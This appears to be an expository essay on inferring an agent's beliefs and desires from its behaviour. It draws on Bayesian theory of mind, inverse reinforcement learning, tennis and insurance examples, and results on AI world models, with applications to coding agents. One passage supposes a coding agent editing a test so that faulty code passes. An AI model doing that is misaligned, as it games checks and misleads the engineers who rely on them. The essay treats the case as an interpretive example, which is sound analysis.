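An agent's confidence can remain hidden even when its utilities are simple, such as when it gets a reward for picking the correct one of two options and nothing for picking the other. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compares people with ChatGPT on a task of this kind. An experimenter draws some balls from one of two cages, A or B, and the subject says which cage they came from. The subject knows the mix of balls in each cage and how likely the experimenter was to draw from it.

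The log-odds of a credence p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when p is one half, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower. Expressed in log-odds, Bayes' rule is a simple addition:

log-odds of A after seeing the balls = log-odds of A before + log(P(balls | A) / P(balls | B))

Multiplying an agent's log-odds by any positive number λ doesn't change their sign, so a credence above one half stays above one half. An agent that always picks the cage it considers more likely will therefore pick the same cage whatever λ is. If the correct credence in A is 0.80, an agent with a λ of 3 has a credence of 0.98, and one with a λ of 0.1 has 0.53. Both pick A every time, and no agent could win more often than they do.

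For the same reason, the student's walk in the worked example became weaker evidence of his credence when β rose from 0.5 to 5. Similarly, if a coding agent looking for a bug always starts with whichever of two files it thinks is more likely to contain the bug, its choice shows which file it suspects more, but not how much more.

The interpreter can still detect an agent that weighs its evidence wrongly against what it knew before. Suppose the prior chance of cage A was 1/3 and the balls are three times as likely to have come from A as from B, so the correct credence in A is 0.6. An agent that gives the balls half their proper weight has a credence of 0.46 in A, so it picks B instead of A. The interpreter cannot detect overconfidence only when the agent inflates the weight of its prior knowledge and its evidence equally.

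Occasional mistakes make confidence visible, because an agent that follows a softmax makes fewer of them when it is more confident. If R is the reward for being right and p is the agent's credence in A,

P(agent picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × R × (2p − 1)))

However, β and R appear only as a product. In the notation of Mu and colleagues, where the agent's noise is σ = 1/β, this product is the ratio R/σ, so doubling both the noise and the stakes leaves the agent's choices unchanged. In the cage experiments, the estimated noise was lower for people who could win a ten-dollar bonus than for the others. As Mu and colleagues point out, the people with a bonus may simply have cared more about being right. An engineer who read β from the agent's code would still have to find out how much the agent wanted to be right.

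Treating R as known and equal to 1, Mu and colleagues prove that the choices of a noisy agent do identify its credences in this task, provided that the experiment includes cases where one cage is almost certain. In practice, the evidence can be very weak. They compare an agent with a λ of 0.8 and a σ of 0.2 to one for which both numbers are a hundred times smaller. The formula gives these results:

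| Correct credence in A | First agent's credence | First agent picks A | Second agent's credence | Second agent picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 92.5% | 0.503 | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% | 0.509 | 99.99% |

The first agent is fairly confident and fairly careless, while the second has almost no confidence in anything but acts on the slightest difference. When the correct credence is 0.80, several hundred choices would not reliably distinguish them. They differ clearly only in extreme cases, because the first agent's credence cannot rise above 1 and its carelessness then limits its accuracy. When the correct credence is 0.99, the first agent makes about one mistake in 117 choices and the second about one in 9,800.

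Varying the stakes is more efficient, and it works on agents that never make mistakes. An experimenter can offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 unit if the balls came from cage A. An agent that makes no mistakes buys the ticket whenever its credence is higher than the price, so each offer can halve the range in which the credence might lie. Ten offers determine it to within about 0.001.

Distance acts like a price in the food-truck scene. If the student values his favourite truck at 20 and the near truck at 10, and has credence 0.8 that his favourite is in the far spot, it is worth going to look if the walk subtracts less than about 6.7 units of utility each way. With credence 0.2, the limit is about 1.1. An interpreter who knew these utilities and saw the student's choices at many distances could infer his credence from the distance at which he stopped going.

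But graded stakes don't solve the problem of the paralysed husband. The interpreter will find the premium at which the wife switches and calculate a credence of 0.90, however many policies and premiums she considers. State-dependent utility adds a fixed amount to the log-odds the interpreter infers, and finer prices only give a more precise measurement of the sum of that amount and her actual log-odds.

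### Assuming the rewards or the beliefs

An interpreter that can't infer both rewards and beliefs can assume one of them. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied how professional players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. In the equilibrium that game theory predicts, every serving strategy would give the server the same chance of winning the game. The data did not fit this prediction, and most of the elite servers could have won significantly more often by choosing their serves differently.

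Rawat and Rust explain how the analysis can also infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. It assumes that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, and it restricts the form that the beliefs can take. The restriction is necessary because, even when the rewards are known, there are too many unknowns to infer from the policy. In the example with ten states and four actions, it would still take 360 numbers to specify the agent's beliefs, but only 30 to specify its policy.

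The conclusion that servers hold mistaken beliefs is only as reliable as the assumption about what they want. A player with a sore shoulder, or one saving a good serve for a later game, might serve in a way that reduces the chance of winning the current one. The method would attribute that choice to a false belief. Few people doubt that professional tennis players want to win, but an engineer can rarely be as sure of what a coding agent wants.

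Economists more often make the opposite assumption, called rational expectations, that the agent's credences about where its actions lead match the actual probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from data and concentrate on the rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn rewards directly from recorded behaviour, without modelling the agent's beliefs, implicitly rely on the same assumption. An engineer can't use rational expectations to find out whether these credences are wrong, because it assumes they are correct.

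Weaker versions of the assumption allow for some error in the agent's beliefs. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao, who infer subjective beliefs without assuming full rational expectations. When the task has a fixed end, their method requires rewards and the effects of actions to stay the same over time. When the task has no end, it requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about one of the variables that describe its situation.

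The same survey describes a method for competing companies. It uses a variable that affects what a company expects its rival to do but not the company's own profits. If the researcher also has good estimates of the company's beliefs at two values of that variable, the method can identify its payoffs and the rest of its beliefs. Researchers who applied this method found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs, and that assuming unbiased beliefs would have led them to underestimate the effects of competition.

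An engineer might look for a similar variable in what an agent reads. A note about how often a command fails should change what the agent expects from the command without changing how much it wants the result. But the engineer would still need to know the agent's beliefs in a couple of cases first.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers agents that find it costly to acquire information. A researcher can first infer one part of the agent's utilities and the cost of information, even without knowing the agent's prior beliefs and even if those beliefs are wrong. Without knowing the prior beliefs, however, the researcher can recover only certain features of the remaining utilities. If the researcher had all the utilities, they could infer the prior beliefs.

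### Changing the environment

When the builders swapped the doors, they gave an interpreter the evidence it needed to distinguish the two students. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turns this into a general method. It sets aside differences that never affect behaviour, such as measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars or adding the same amount to every state's reward. Other differences are hidden only because the agent has not been in an environment where they would change what it does.

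An agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls so that y is off the shortest path can show whether the agent will make a detour for it. Another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, can show that the agent prefers y when x is far enough away, which helps show how the two rewards compare.

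Amin and Singh show that a few experiments are enough to estimate an agent's rewards if the experimenter can arrange any environment. The experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, eliminating half the candidates for the best state in each experiment, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. This is close to Ramsey's procedure, with moves in place of bets. With 100 states, about 20 experiments would determine every reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

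Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many methods that used a single maze had an average maximum error of more than 5, too large to establish how the big reward compares with the small ones.

Cao and colleagues prove that an interpreter can recover a softmax agent's rewards up to a constant from its policies in two environments, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when a pair of environments is sufficient. These theorems assume complete knowledge of the agent's policy. According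 to work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that Rawat and Rust cite, the environments must also differ by enough to keep the error in the rewards small when data is limited.

All of these results are about desires, and they assume that the agent knows how each environment works. A student who wants lunch in the courtyard but hasn't heard about the building work will keep using the left door. An interpreter who assumes he knows about it will conclude that he likes the door.

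The interpreter could avoid this mistake by inferring the student's rewards only after he had learned where the doors led. It could then use those rewards to interpret his choices in a building he didn't know. As in Reddy and colleagues' two-stage procedure, something must stay fixed while the interpreter infers the rest. Giving an agent many different goals in one environment is a more direct way to learn what it believes about that environment, and is the basis of theorems about the world models of AI agents.

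### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas solves the insurance problem by asking the wife about something else. Suppose her husband joins a trial of a new drug, and she knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, but not which he received. She cares very much whether he recovers, but given that he does or doesn't, she has no reason to care which he took. A dollar is therefore worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo, as long as the outcome for him is the same in both cases.

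The interpreter can exploit this with bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose the bets show that her credence that he received the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he stays paralysed. Her overall credence that he received it is 0.50, so if q is her credence in recovery during the trial,

0.80 × q + 0.40 × (1 − q) = 0.50

and q is 0.25. From these numbers the interpreter can work out her credence in every combination:

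| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo does nothing, so her credence that her husband will recover if he received it should equal her credence before anyone mentioned a trial. That credence is 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.10. The interpreter can now return to the insurance policy and infer that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he does not.

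The drug trial is what Tsakas calls a proxy, and it must meet four conditions. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once the original question is settled. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave the agent's original belief unchanged. The agent must accept the announced probability of 50%. The agent must also think that the proxy and the original question are related in a way that distinguishes the possible answers. If there are only two possible answers, this just means that the proxy and the question are not independent. The agent's choices can confirm the fourth condition if the first holds, but they can never confirm the first three.

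Tsakas acknowledges that his method still needs assumptions. He compares a proxy to an instrumental variable, which economists use when they can't defend an assumption about the variable that interests them but can defend a similar one about a variable they choose. The wife presumably cares whether her husband recovers, but she plausibly doesn't care which pill he took. If no trial is available, the interpreter could tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, and that there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing.

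A weak proxy makes the inferred credence unreliable. If the wife thought the drug hardly worked, her two answers might be 0.52 and 0.49, which would imply an original credence of 0.32. Changing the second answer to 0.495 would reduce that credence to 0.19. The calculation also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but Tsakas (2022) suggests using additional data to measure how an agent departs from the rule and correcting for it.

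An engineer could try something similar with the coding agent. Before the database change, the engineer might tell the agent that a coin toss will decide whether the usual migration tool or a more reliable one makes the change. The agent could then bet on which tool was used, with some bets counting only if the change fails and others only if it succeeds. Its bets would reveal its credence that the change would fail with the usual tool, however much it wants to avoid losing data. This works only if the agent wants whatever the bets pay, has no preference between the tools themselves, and believes what the engineer says about the coin.

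## Priors and the space of candidate minds

When two explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, an inverse-planning program still gives each a probability, because the interpreter assigned them prior probabilities before the agent acted. The interpreter also chose which propositions the agent could have credences about, and whether to consider that the system might not be an agent. In the worked example, the interpreter considered only the student's credence about one truck, gave all four combinations of credence and utility the same prior probability, and assumed that the student was looking for lunch.

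### How much the prior matters

The interpreter in that example started with probability 0.5 that the student had the high credence, and raised it to 0.67 after seeing him go to look. If it had started at 0.2, perhaps because the favourite truck rarely comes to campus, the same walk would have raised the probability only to 0.33. Two interpreters with the same forward model can therefore see the same walk and disagree about whether the student was probably confident or probably doubtful.

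The two interpreters would still agree about the strength of the evidence. If we average over the two possible utilities, a student with the high credence is about twice as likely to go and look as one with the low credence, so the walk roughly doubles the odds of the high credence. The first interpreter goes from 1:1 to about 2:1, and the second from 1:4 to about 1:2. An engineer who receives an inferred credence could also ask for this factor and combine it with a different prior.

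The factor itself depends on how probable the interpreter thinks each utility is. If the strong desire has a prior probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the factor rises to about 2.5, and an interpreter who gave the high credence a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.71. The walk is better evidence that the agent expects to find the truck if he probably has only a mild preference for it.

Further observations can make the prior matter less. Suppose the student's credence is the same every morning, he goes to look every day, and the interpreter knows that the favourite truck is worth 48 to him. Each walk multiplies the odds of the high credence by about 1.8. After five days, an interpreter who gave the high credence a prior probability of 0.2 reaches 0.83, and one who began at 0.5 reaches 0.95. After ten days they are at 0.990 and 0.997.

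The two interpreters converge only if both give the true hypothesis a nonzero prior probability, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0. The hypotheses must also predict different behaviour. The student with credence 0.2 and his double, who has credence 0.8 and state-dependent utilities, are equally likely to go and look, so no observation changes the odds between them. An interpreter who initially thinks the double is a hundred times less probable will still think so after a thousand days.

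An interpreter with a poor prior can still make accurate predictions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a bound on how much a poor prior can harm prediction. The loss on each observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the interpreter gave it. If the true hypothesis began with probability w, the interpreter's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's own loss by at most log(1/w), however many observations there are. For a w of 0.01, this is about 4.6. The prior therefore matters less to an engineer who only wants to predict an agent over many actions than to one who wants to know what the agent believes.

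An engineer can often restart an AI agent from the same state and watch it choose again, which is impossible with a person. The extra observations make it easier to overcome a poor prior about any credence that affects the agent's choices. The prior matters most when the agent has acted only once and the engineer has to decide whether to let it continue.

An interpreter that tries to be neutral by giving every hypothesis the same probability must still choose what counts as a hypothesis, and that choice affects its conclusions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* compares two such priors on puzzles in which an agent knows which boxes contain which keys and the observer does not. With two boxes that may each be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue key, there are nine possible arrangements. If all nine are equally probable, the chance that box 1 holds a red key is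 1/3, and the chance that at least one box does is 5/9. If the interpreter instead gives each statement a probability of 0.5, the two statements start out equally probable. In a study with 18 puzzles and 100 participants, the model's conclusions about the agent's beliefs correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 when every statement began at 0.5, and at 0.86 when every arrangement was equally probable.

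Because each statement starts at a probability of 0.5, the model's answer, such as the 0.67 in the worked example, measures only how strongly the agent's actions support the statement over its negation. The paper suggests that people will say an agent believes something only if they have evidence for that belief, and acknowledges that this isn't orthodox Bayesian reasoning. That rule may be sensible in conversation, but an engineer who already knows that a certain kind of agent is rarely confident about database changes shouldn't ignore that knowledge.

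### Which beliefs to consider

Baker and colleagues specified by hand that the student's beliefs would be about the arrangement of the trucks. A coding agent might have credences about whether a file exists, whether a test is reliable, whether anyone will read its report, and so on, with no natural limit to the list.

People seem to narrow the list of candidate beliefs by asking which ones affected the agent's actions. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants watched an agent collect keys from boxes on its way to a goal, then ranked statements about what it believed the boxes contained. The statements' accuracy and informativeness together predicted the rankings reasonably well, but the best single predictor was how causally relevant a belief was to the agent's actions. An interpreter could follow a similar rule and consider a proposition only if a different credence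 in it would have changed what the agent was likely to do, though someone would still have to come up with the propositions to test.

Several recent programs give part of this job to a language model. One is LAIP, the program that *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes. In its main test, an agent walks through a set of rooms towards a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant, and can see whether a restaurant is open only from certain rooms. LAIP works as follows:

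1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes 20 hypotheses about the agent's preferences, with a prior probability for each. For the main results, the researchers replaced these probabilities with equal ones.
2. At each step, the program tells the language model where the agent is and what it can see. For each hypothesis separately, the language model estimates how likely the agent would be to make each available move.
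3. The program rescales these estimates so that they add up to 1.
4. The agent moves, and the program updates the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule.
5. The updated probabilities become the prior for the next step.

In one case, the agent walks far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the agent liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o alone gave it 1% when asked for the answer directly and 12% when asked to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP gave this hypothesis only 0.3% and split 42% among the hypotheses that the agent chose at random, that it wasn't picky, and that it was deciding according to its plans after lunch.

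A second study compared LAIP with an exact Bayesian calculation, using seven language models and ten routes. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. When the language model also had to apply Bayes' rule, GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.62 to about 0, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.94 to 0.97. The weaker models could estimate how people behave but could not combine the estimates. These models are now old, and current ones may need less help.

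Neither study tested whether LAIP can infer a credence. The hypotheses were about preferences, and the exact calculation gave the agent a fixed initial credence of 0.95 that each restaurant was open.

LAIP has also interpreted behaviour without a fixed list of moves. In this test, a second language model played a coworker called Alice. LAIP's own language model wrote 20 hypotheses about what she liked to eat, and the program then observed four of her meals. At three of them she had a reason not to eat what she liked, such as being ill or being in a small town with only fast food. LAIP gave Thai and Indian food, two of her real preferences, a total probability of 0.37, while a language model without the Bayesian steps gave them 0.05. But Alice ate Thai food at only one of the four meals and Indian food at none, so the 0.19 that LAIP gave Indian food probably came more from its language model's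 assumptions than from her choices.

One of the 20 hypotheses, that Alice's favourite cuisine was something unexpected and unknown, ended with a probability of 0.06. A catch-all like this allows for an incomplete list, but the program still has to estimate how somebody with an unknown preference would behave, which is close to guessing.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) present a program called LIRAS in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. A language model that can interpret images writes code describing the objects in a scene, the possible actions and their effects. It also writes the candidate beliefs, goals, rewards and costs. LIRAS gives every candidate the same prior probability and then runs ordinary inverse planning.

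On the 78 food-truck animations from 2017, LIRAS's conclusions correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of beliefs and 0.75 with their ratings of desires. The hand-built model of Baker and colleagues reached 0.78 and 0.91 on 73 of those animations. When the language model wrote the same code but answered the questions itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. So the language model could write a usable set of hypotheses for this puzzle even though it couldn't reason with them.

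The puzzle was easy to describe. LIRAS received a full list of possible actions and rules, such as that people cannot walk through buildings. It also discarded any code that failed to run and tried again until it had code that ran. A missing hypothesis would not cause an error, so this check could not detect it.

Another approach keeps the hypotheses fixed and uses the language model only for the likelihood. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, interpret a simulated person searching an apartment. Their program compares possible combinations of goal and belief by how probable each makes the person's actions. They first train a small language model on simulated household behaviour, then use it to correct a much larger one:

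corrected probability of an action ∝ large model's probability × (small model's probability after training / small model's probability before training)

The program answered 81.3% of questions correctly on MMToM-QA, a test about people's goals and beliefs. Human participants answered 93.0% correctly, and the same large model without the correction answered 69.4%. An engineer might try to adapt the likelihood to a coding agent in the same way, by training the small model on the agent's logs. But the logs would show only what the agent read and did, while the household simulator recorded the goal and belief behind every action.

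The conclusion also depends on the list of actions that the agent could have taken but didn't. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write that list. In one of its stories, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. This suggests that they are close, but the evidence is much weaker if they had no easy way to cut the burrito in half. The language model proposes alternatives and scores each for effort, for how well it satisfies the pair's desire, and for how much it exposes them to each other. A fixed formula, chosen by the researchers, combines these scores. In four experiments about sharing food, the resulting predictions had correlations of about 0.99 with the average changes in people's opinions.

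Inferred credences also depend on which alternatives the interpreter considers. Suppose the student in the worked example could have checked an app that shows where the trucks are, at a cost of 1 unit, but set off without checking. If the interpreter includes this option, the probability that he had the high credence is 0.87 instead of 0.67, because a doubtful student with a strong desire would probably have checked first. If a coding agent changes a database without first testing the change on a copy, an engineer who doesn't realize it could have run that test will underestimate how confident it was.

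Chen and colleagues deliberately give every hypothesis the same prior probability, so that the predictions reflect only what the action reveals. They also compare the model with changes in people's opinions rather than with the opinions themselves. They acknowledge that the model therefore cannot capture how a firmly held prior would make someone's opinion change less. An engineer still has to choose a prior, because they need to know what the agent believes and not just how far to revise an opinion about it.

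### Priors taken from human text

These four programs interpret people or simulated characters. A language model chose Alice's meals, but it was playing a person with ordinary tastes. None of the papers tests its method on an AI agent doing a task of its own.

A language model may still be a good source of hypotheses about a coding agent. People wrote the tools the agent uses and the instructions it follows, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both. If the agent is also built on a language model, that model was trained on much of the same text.

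Some assumptions that work for people will be wrong for an AI agent. A person may skip a check because they are tired, but running an extra command may take the agent almost no effort. The agent may also begin each session with no record of the last, so it may not know about a file it wrote yesterday, which a person would usually remember. A wrong assumption about effort or memory will distort the credences inferred from the agent's behavior, even if the list of candidate propositions is right.

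Suppose a coding agent edits a test so that faulty code passes it. A language model might propose that the agent believes the test is mistaken, or that it wants tests to pass whether or not the code works. The model would probably propose the second explanation because people have written about AI systems that behave this way. The prior probabilities it assigns are less reliable, because how often people write about a motive is a poor guide to how often agents have it. The model may not propose a motive that nobody has described.

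*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* warns that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, which the program could then reinforce. Chen and colleagues told their language model to answer as an ordinary adult from the United States. They point out that such models disproportionately reflect Western norms, that instructions don't fully correct this, and that researchers studying other cultures should check the model's output against data from those communities. For an AI agent, the equivalent data would come from the agent itself, in tasks where the engineer has good independent evidence of what it wants.

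### Whether the system is an agent at all

Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) attributes beliefs and desires to anything whose movements it is given, even a student who is walking out of habit. Interpreters can infer the habit only if they include habit among the hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a general comparison between agents and what they call devices. They describe a device by a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The interpreter calculates how probable the behaviour is on average over a set of possible devices, and does the same for a set of possible agents. If it begins with a probability of one half for each kind,

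P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / (P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices))

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move from the previous move and what is directly in front of the triangle. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons and may make mistakes.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
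|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | About 4 in a billion |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 0.99999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The initial probability of one half matters only when the evidence is weak. An interpreter who started with a 0.9 probability that each triangle was an agent would end with about 0.43 for the random triangle instead of 0.08, but would be just as sure that the circling triangle was a device.

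The set of agents the interpreter considers can matter more. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. A device explained this path much better than an agent that never changes its goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, they inferred that the triangle was almost certainly an agent.

The student example shows where this kind of comparison can fail. Suppose the interpreter adds a habitual student, who always walks around the building, and gives him a prior probability of 0.1. One walk raises this to 0.20, and ten walks on ten days raise it to 0.31, where it stays. A student with the high credence and the strong desire would also go every day, so more walks cannot distinguish him from the habitual one. The interpreter would have to change the situation, for example by putting up a sign outside the office saying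 that the favourite truck isn't coming, which wouldn't stop the habitual student.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues that requires this kind of test. Under this definition, an agent is a system that would act differently if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. For example, an engineer could tell a coding agent that the backup command no longer makes a copy and see whether the agent stops running it.

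Orseau and colleagues hold that whether a system is an agent depends partly on who is describing it. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room at the right temperature". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without searching ahead. An interpreter will still find it easier to describe as an agent, because its goal of winning at Go is easy to state, while its rule is a huge list of numbers. A high probability of agency therefore doesn't show that a system contains a planner. The experiments also don't show when attributing credences helps, because the agents in them always know the layout of the grid.

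*Mental inference* (Burger and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) models several kinds of mind, rather than just a choice between agent and device. Each kind generates behaviour in a different way, and the model uses Bayesian inference to choose between them. People who watched short animations of moving shapes could accurately infer the agents' mental capacities within a few seconds. A similar comparison could help with AI systems, since an engineer needs to know whether a coding agent remembers any of yesterday's work before inferring what it believes about that work.

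### Simplicity as a prior over minds

Favouring simple hypotheses is one way to assign priors without judging each hypothesis separately. In the version that Orseau and colleagues discuss, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe as a computer program has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. The prior covers every hypothesis that a computer could run, so nobody has to list them, but it cannot be calculated exactly.

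A prior that favours short programs limits how strongly any amount of behaviour can favour describing a system as an agent rather than a device. Any agent can be redescribed as a device by writing its planner into the device's rule, so the agent description is shorter by at most the length of the planner. A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this limit, but it counts planning time against the device description and not the agent description, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty for goals, though observing the system cannot show whether that penalty is right. With the doubled penalty, a goal that takes 20 bits to describe would start out about a million times less probable than before.

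Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies a simplicity prior to a world in which nobody has said what the agents are. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, so a formal version has to say who has preferences and what they are. Oesterheld's world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change according to a fixed rule. Any pattern of cells might have preferences, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible utility function u:

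P(u | pattern) ∝ P(pattern | u) × P(u)

The likelihood, P(pattern | u), is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put this pattern there. It is low if many other patterns would have done just as well. For example, disorder increases almost everywhere, so a pattern that increases it probably doesn't have that as its goal. The prior, P(u), is lower for complicated utility functions, including those that someone could invent to suit a particular pattern.

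Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity cannot rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward. Oesterheld's method avoids many of these pairs because it assumes a roughly rational chooser, but it may therefore misinterpret an agent with systematic biases, such as a smoker who wants to quit. Oesterheld also accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective, so two people who follow the same formula could disagree about which preferences to attribute to a pattern.

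Beliefs turned out to be harder. Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, tries crediting an agent with believing whatever one could infer from its physical state. For example, if Anna has spent her life reading about the environment and visiting conservation areas, her brain contains a lot of information about it. On this proposal, she believes whatever an ideal reader of her brain would conclude about the state of the environment.

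Oesterheld points out that agents often don't draw the conclusions their information supports. For example, Bob knows how common car accidents are and how much he drives, which together imply a 0.01% chance that he will die in a crash next year. But he thinks he drives better than most people and puts the chance at 0.0001%. The proposal would assign him a credence of 0.01% instead of the one he holds. Oesterheld concludes that assuming rationality works well enough for preferences to avoid immediate refutation, but seems to fail for beliefs.

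An engineer who read an AI agent's credences from everything stored in its network could make the same mistake, because the network may contain information the agent never uses. The ideal reader also needs a prior over possible histories of the world to draw any conclusion from Anna's brain, so the credence it attributes to her depends partly on its own prior. Oesterheld suggests looking only at the algorithm the agent carries out, but adds that it is difficult to say which computation a physical system is performing.

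## What an AI agent's behaviour reveals about its world model

Two 2025 papers from Google DeepMind reach different but compatible conclusions about how much an agent's behaviour reveals, because they make different assumptions about what the interpreter can do and already knows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an interpreter can recover an accurate model of the environment from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an interpreter who has seen everything an agent does in one environment may still be unable to say which of two options the agent would choose in another.

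Both papers are about an agent's world model, which here means its credences about what will happen if it acts in a certain way.

### Setting goals to measure credences

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions don't change over time. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random.

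The simplest goal an engineer can give this agent is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. The engineer can also combine these simple goals as sub-goals in a sequence, or give the agent several sequences and count completing any one as success. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to satisfy any axioms of rational choice.

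The proof relies on goals that make the agent choose between two predictions. Suppose an engineer wants to measure the coding agent's credence that a database change will fail. The engineer sets up a test copy of the database, which the agent can restore after each run, and tells the agent to run the change 20 times. The agent succeeds if it first opens file A and then gets at most r failures, or first opens file B and then gets more than r.

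If the agent's credence in failure on each run is 0.3, it will assign a probability of 0.42 to at most 5 failures and 0.61 to at most 6. It will therefore open file B when r is 5 and file A when r is 6. The engineer can find where the agent switches by trying different values of r. A switch at 6 implies a credence between about 0.28 and 0.33. An agent with a credence of 0.1 would switch at 2.

This test separates belief from desire because the engineer has chosen what counts as success. When the student walked to the far spot, a strong desire for his favourite food could have made up for a low credence that the truck was there. Here the agent wants to be right about the number of failures, so its choice depends on its credence. Inverse planning infers a goal from an agent's behaviour and a model of the world. Richens and colleagues describe their method, which infers the model from the behaviour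 and the goals, as the missing counterpart of inverse planning.

If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the interpreter's estimate of it, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this maximum error for a P of 0.3. The test with 20 runs has a depth of 41, because each run adds two sub-goals and the opening choice adds one.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
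|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Greater depth compensates for a high failure rate. In a long series of runs, one of the two predictions is almost certain to be right unless r is close to the expected number of failures. Even an agent that does badly compared with the best agent has to choose correctly in these near-certain cases, and they are enough to locate the switch.

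The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the change fails once in 1,000 runs, then at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 the error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability. A very competent agent can therefore still estimate the probability of a rare disaster poorly, and that may be the credence the engineer most needs to know.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's world model can't be recovered from its behaviour if the agent is competent only at goals for the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. For the same reason, the choices of the agent that always picked the likelier cage didn't reveal how confident it was.

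In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### From the true probabilities to the agent's credences

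The theorem concerns the true probabilities, which a competent agent's choices must reflect. An interpreter who wants to detect false beliefs needs a different assumption. Suppose the database change fails 30% of the time, but the agent puts the probability at 10%. When r is 2, the agent opens file A and succeeds only 3.5% of the time, although file B would have given it a 96% chance of success, so judged by its results it is not competent at the task.

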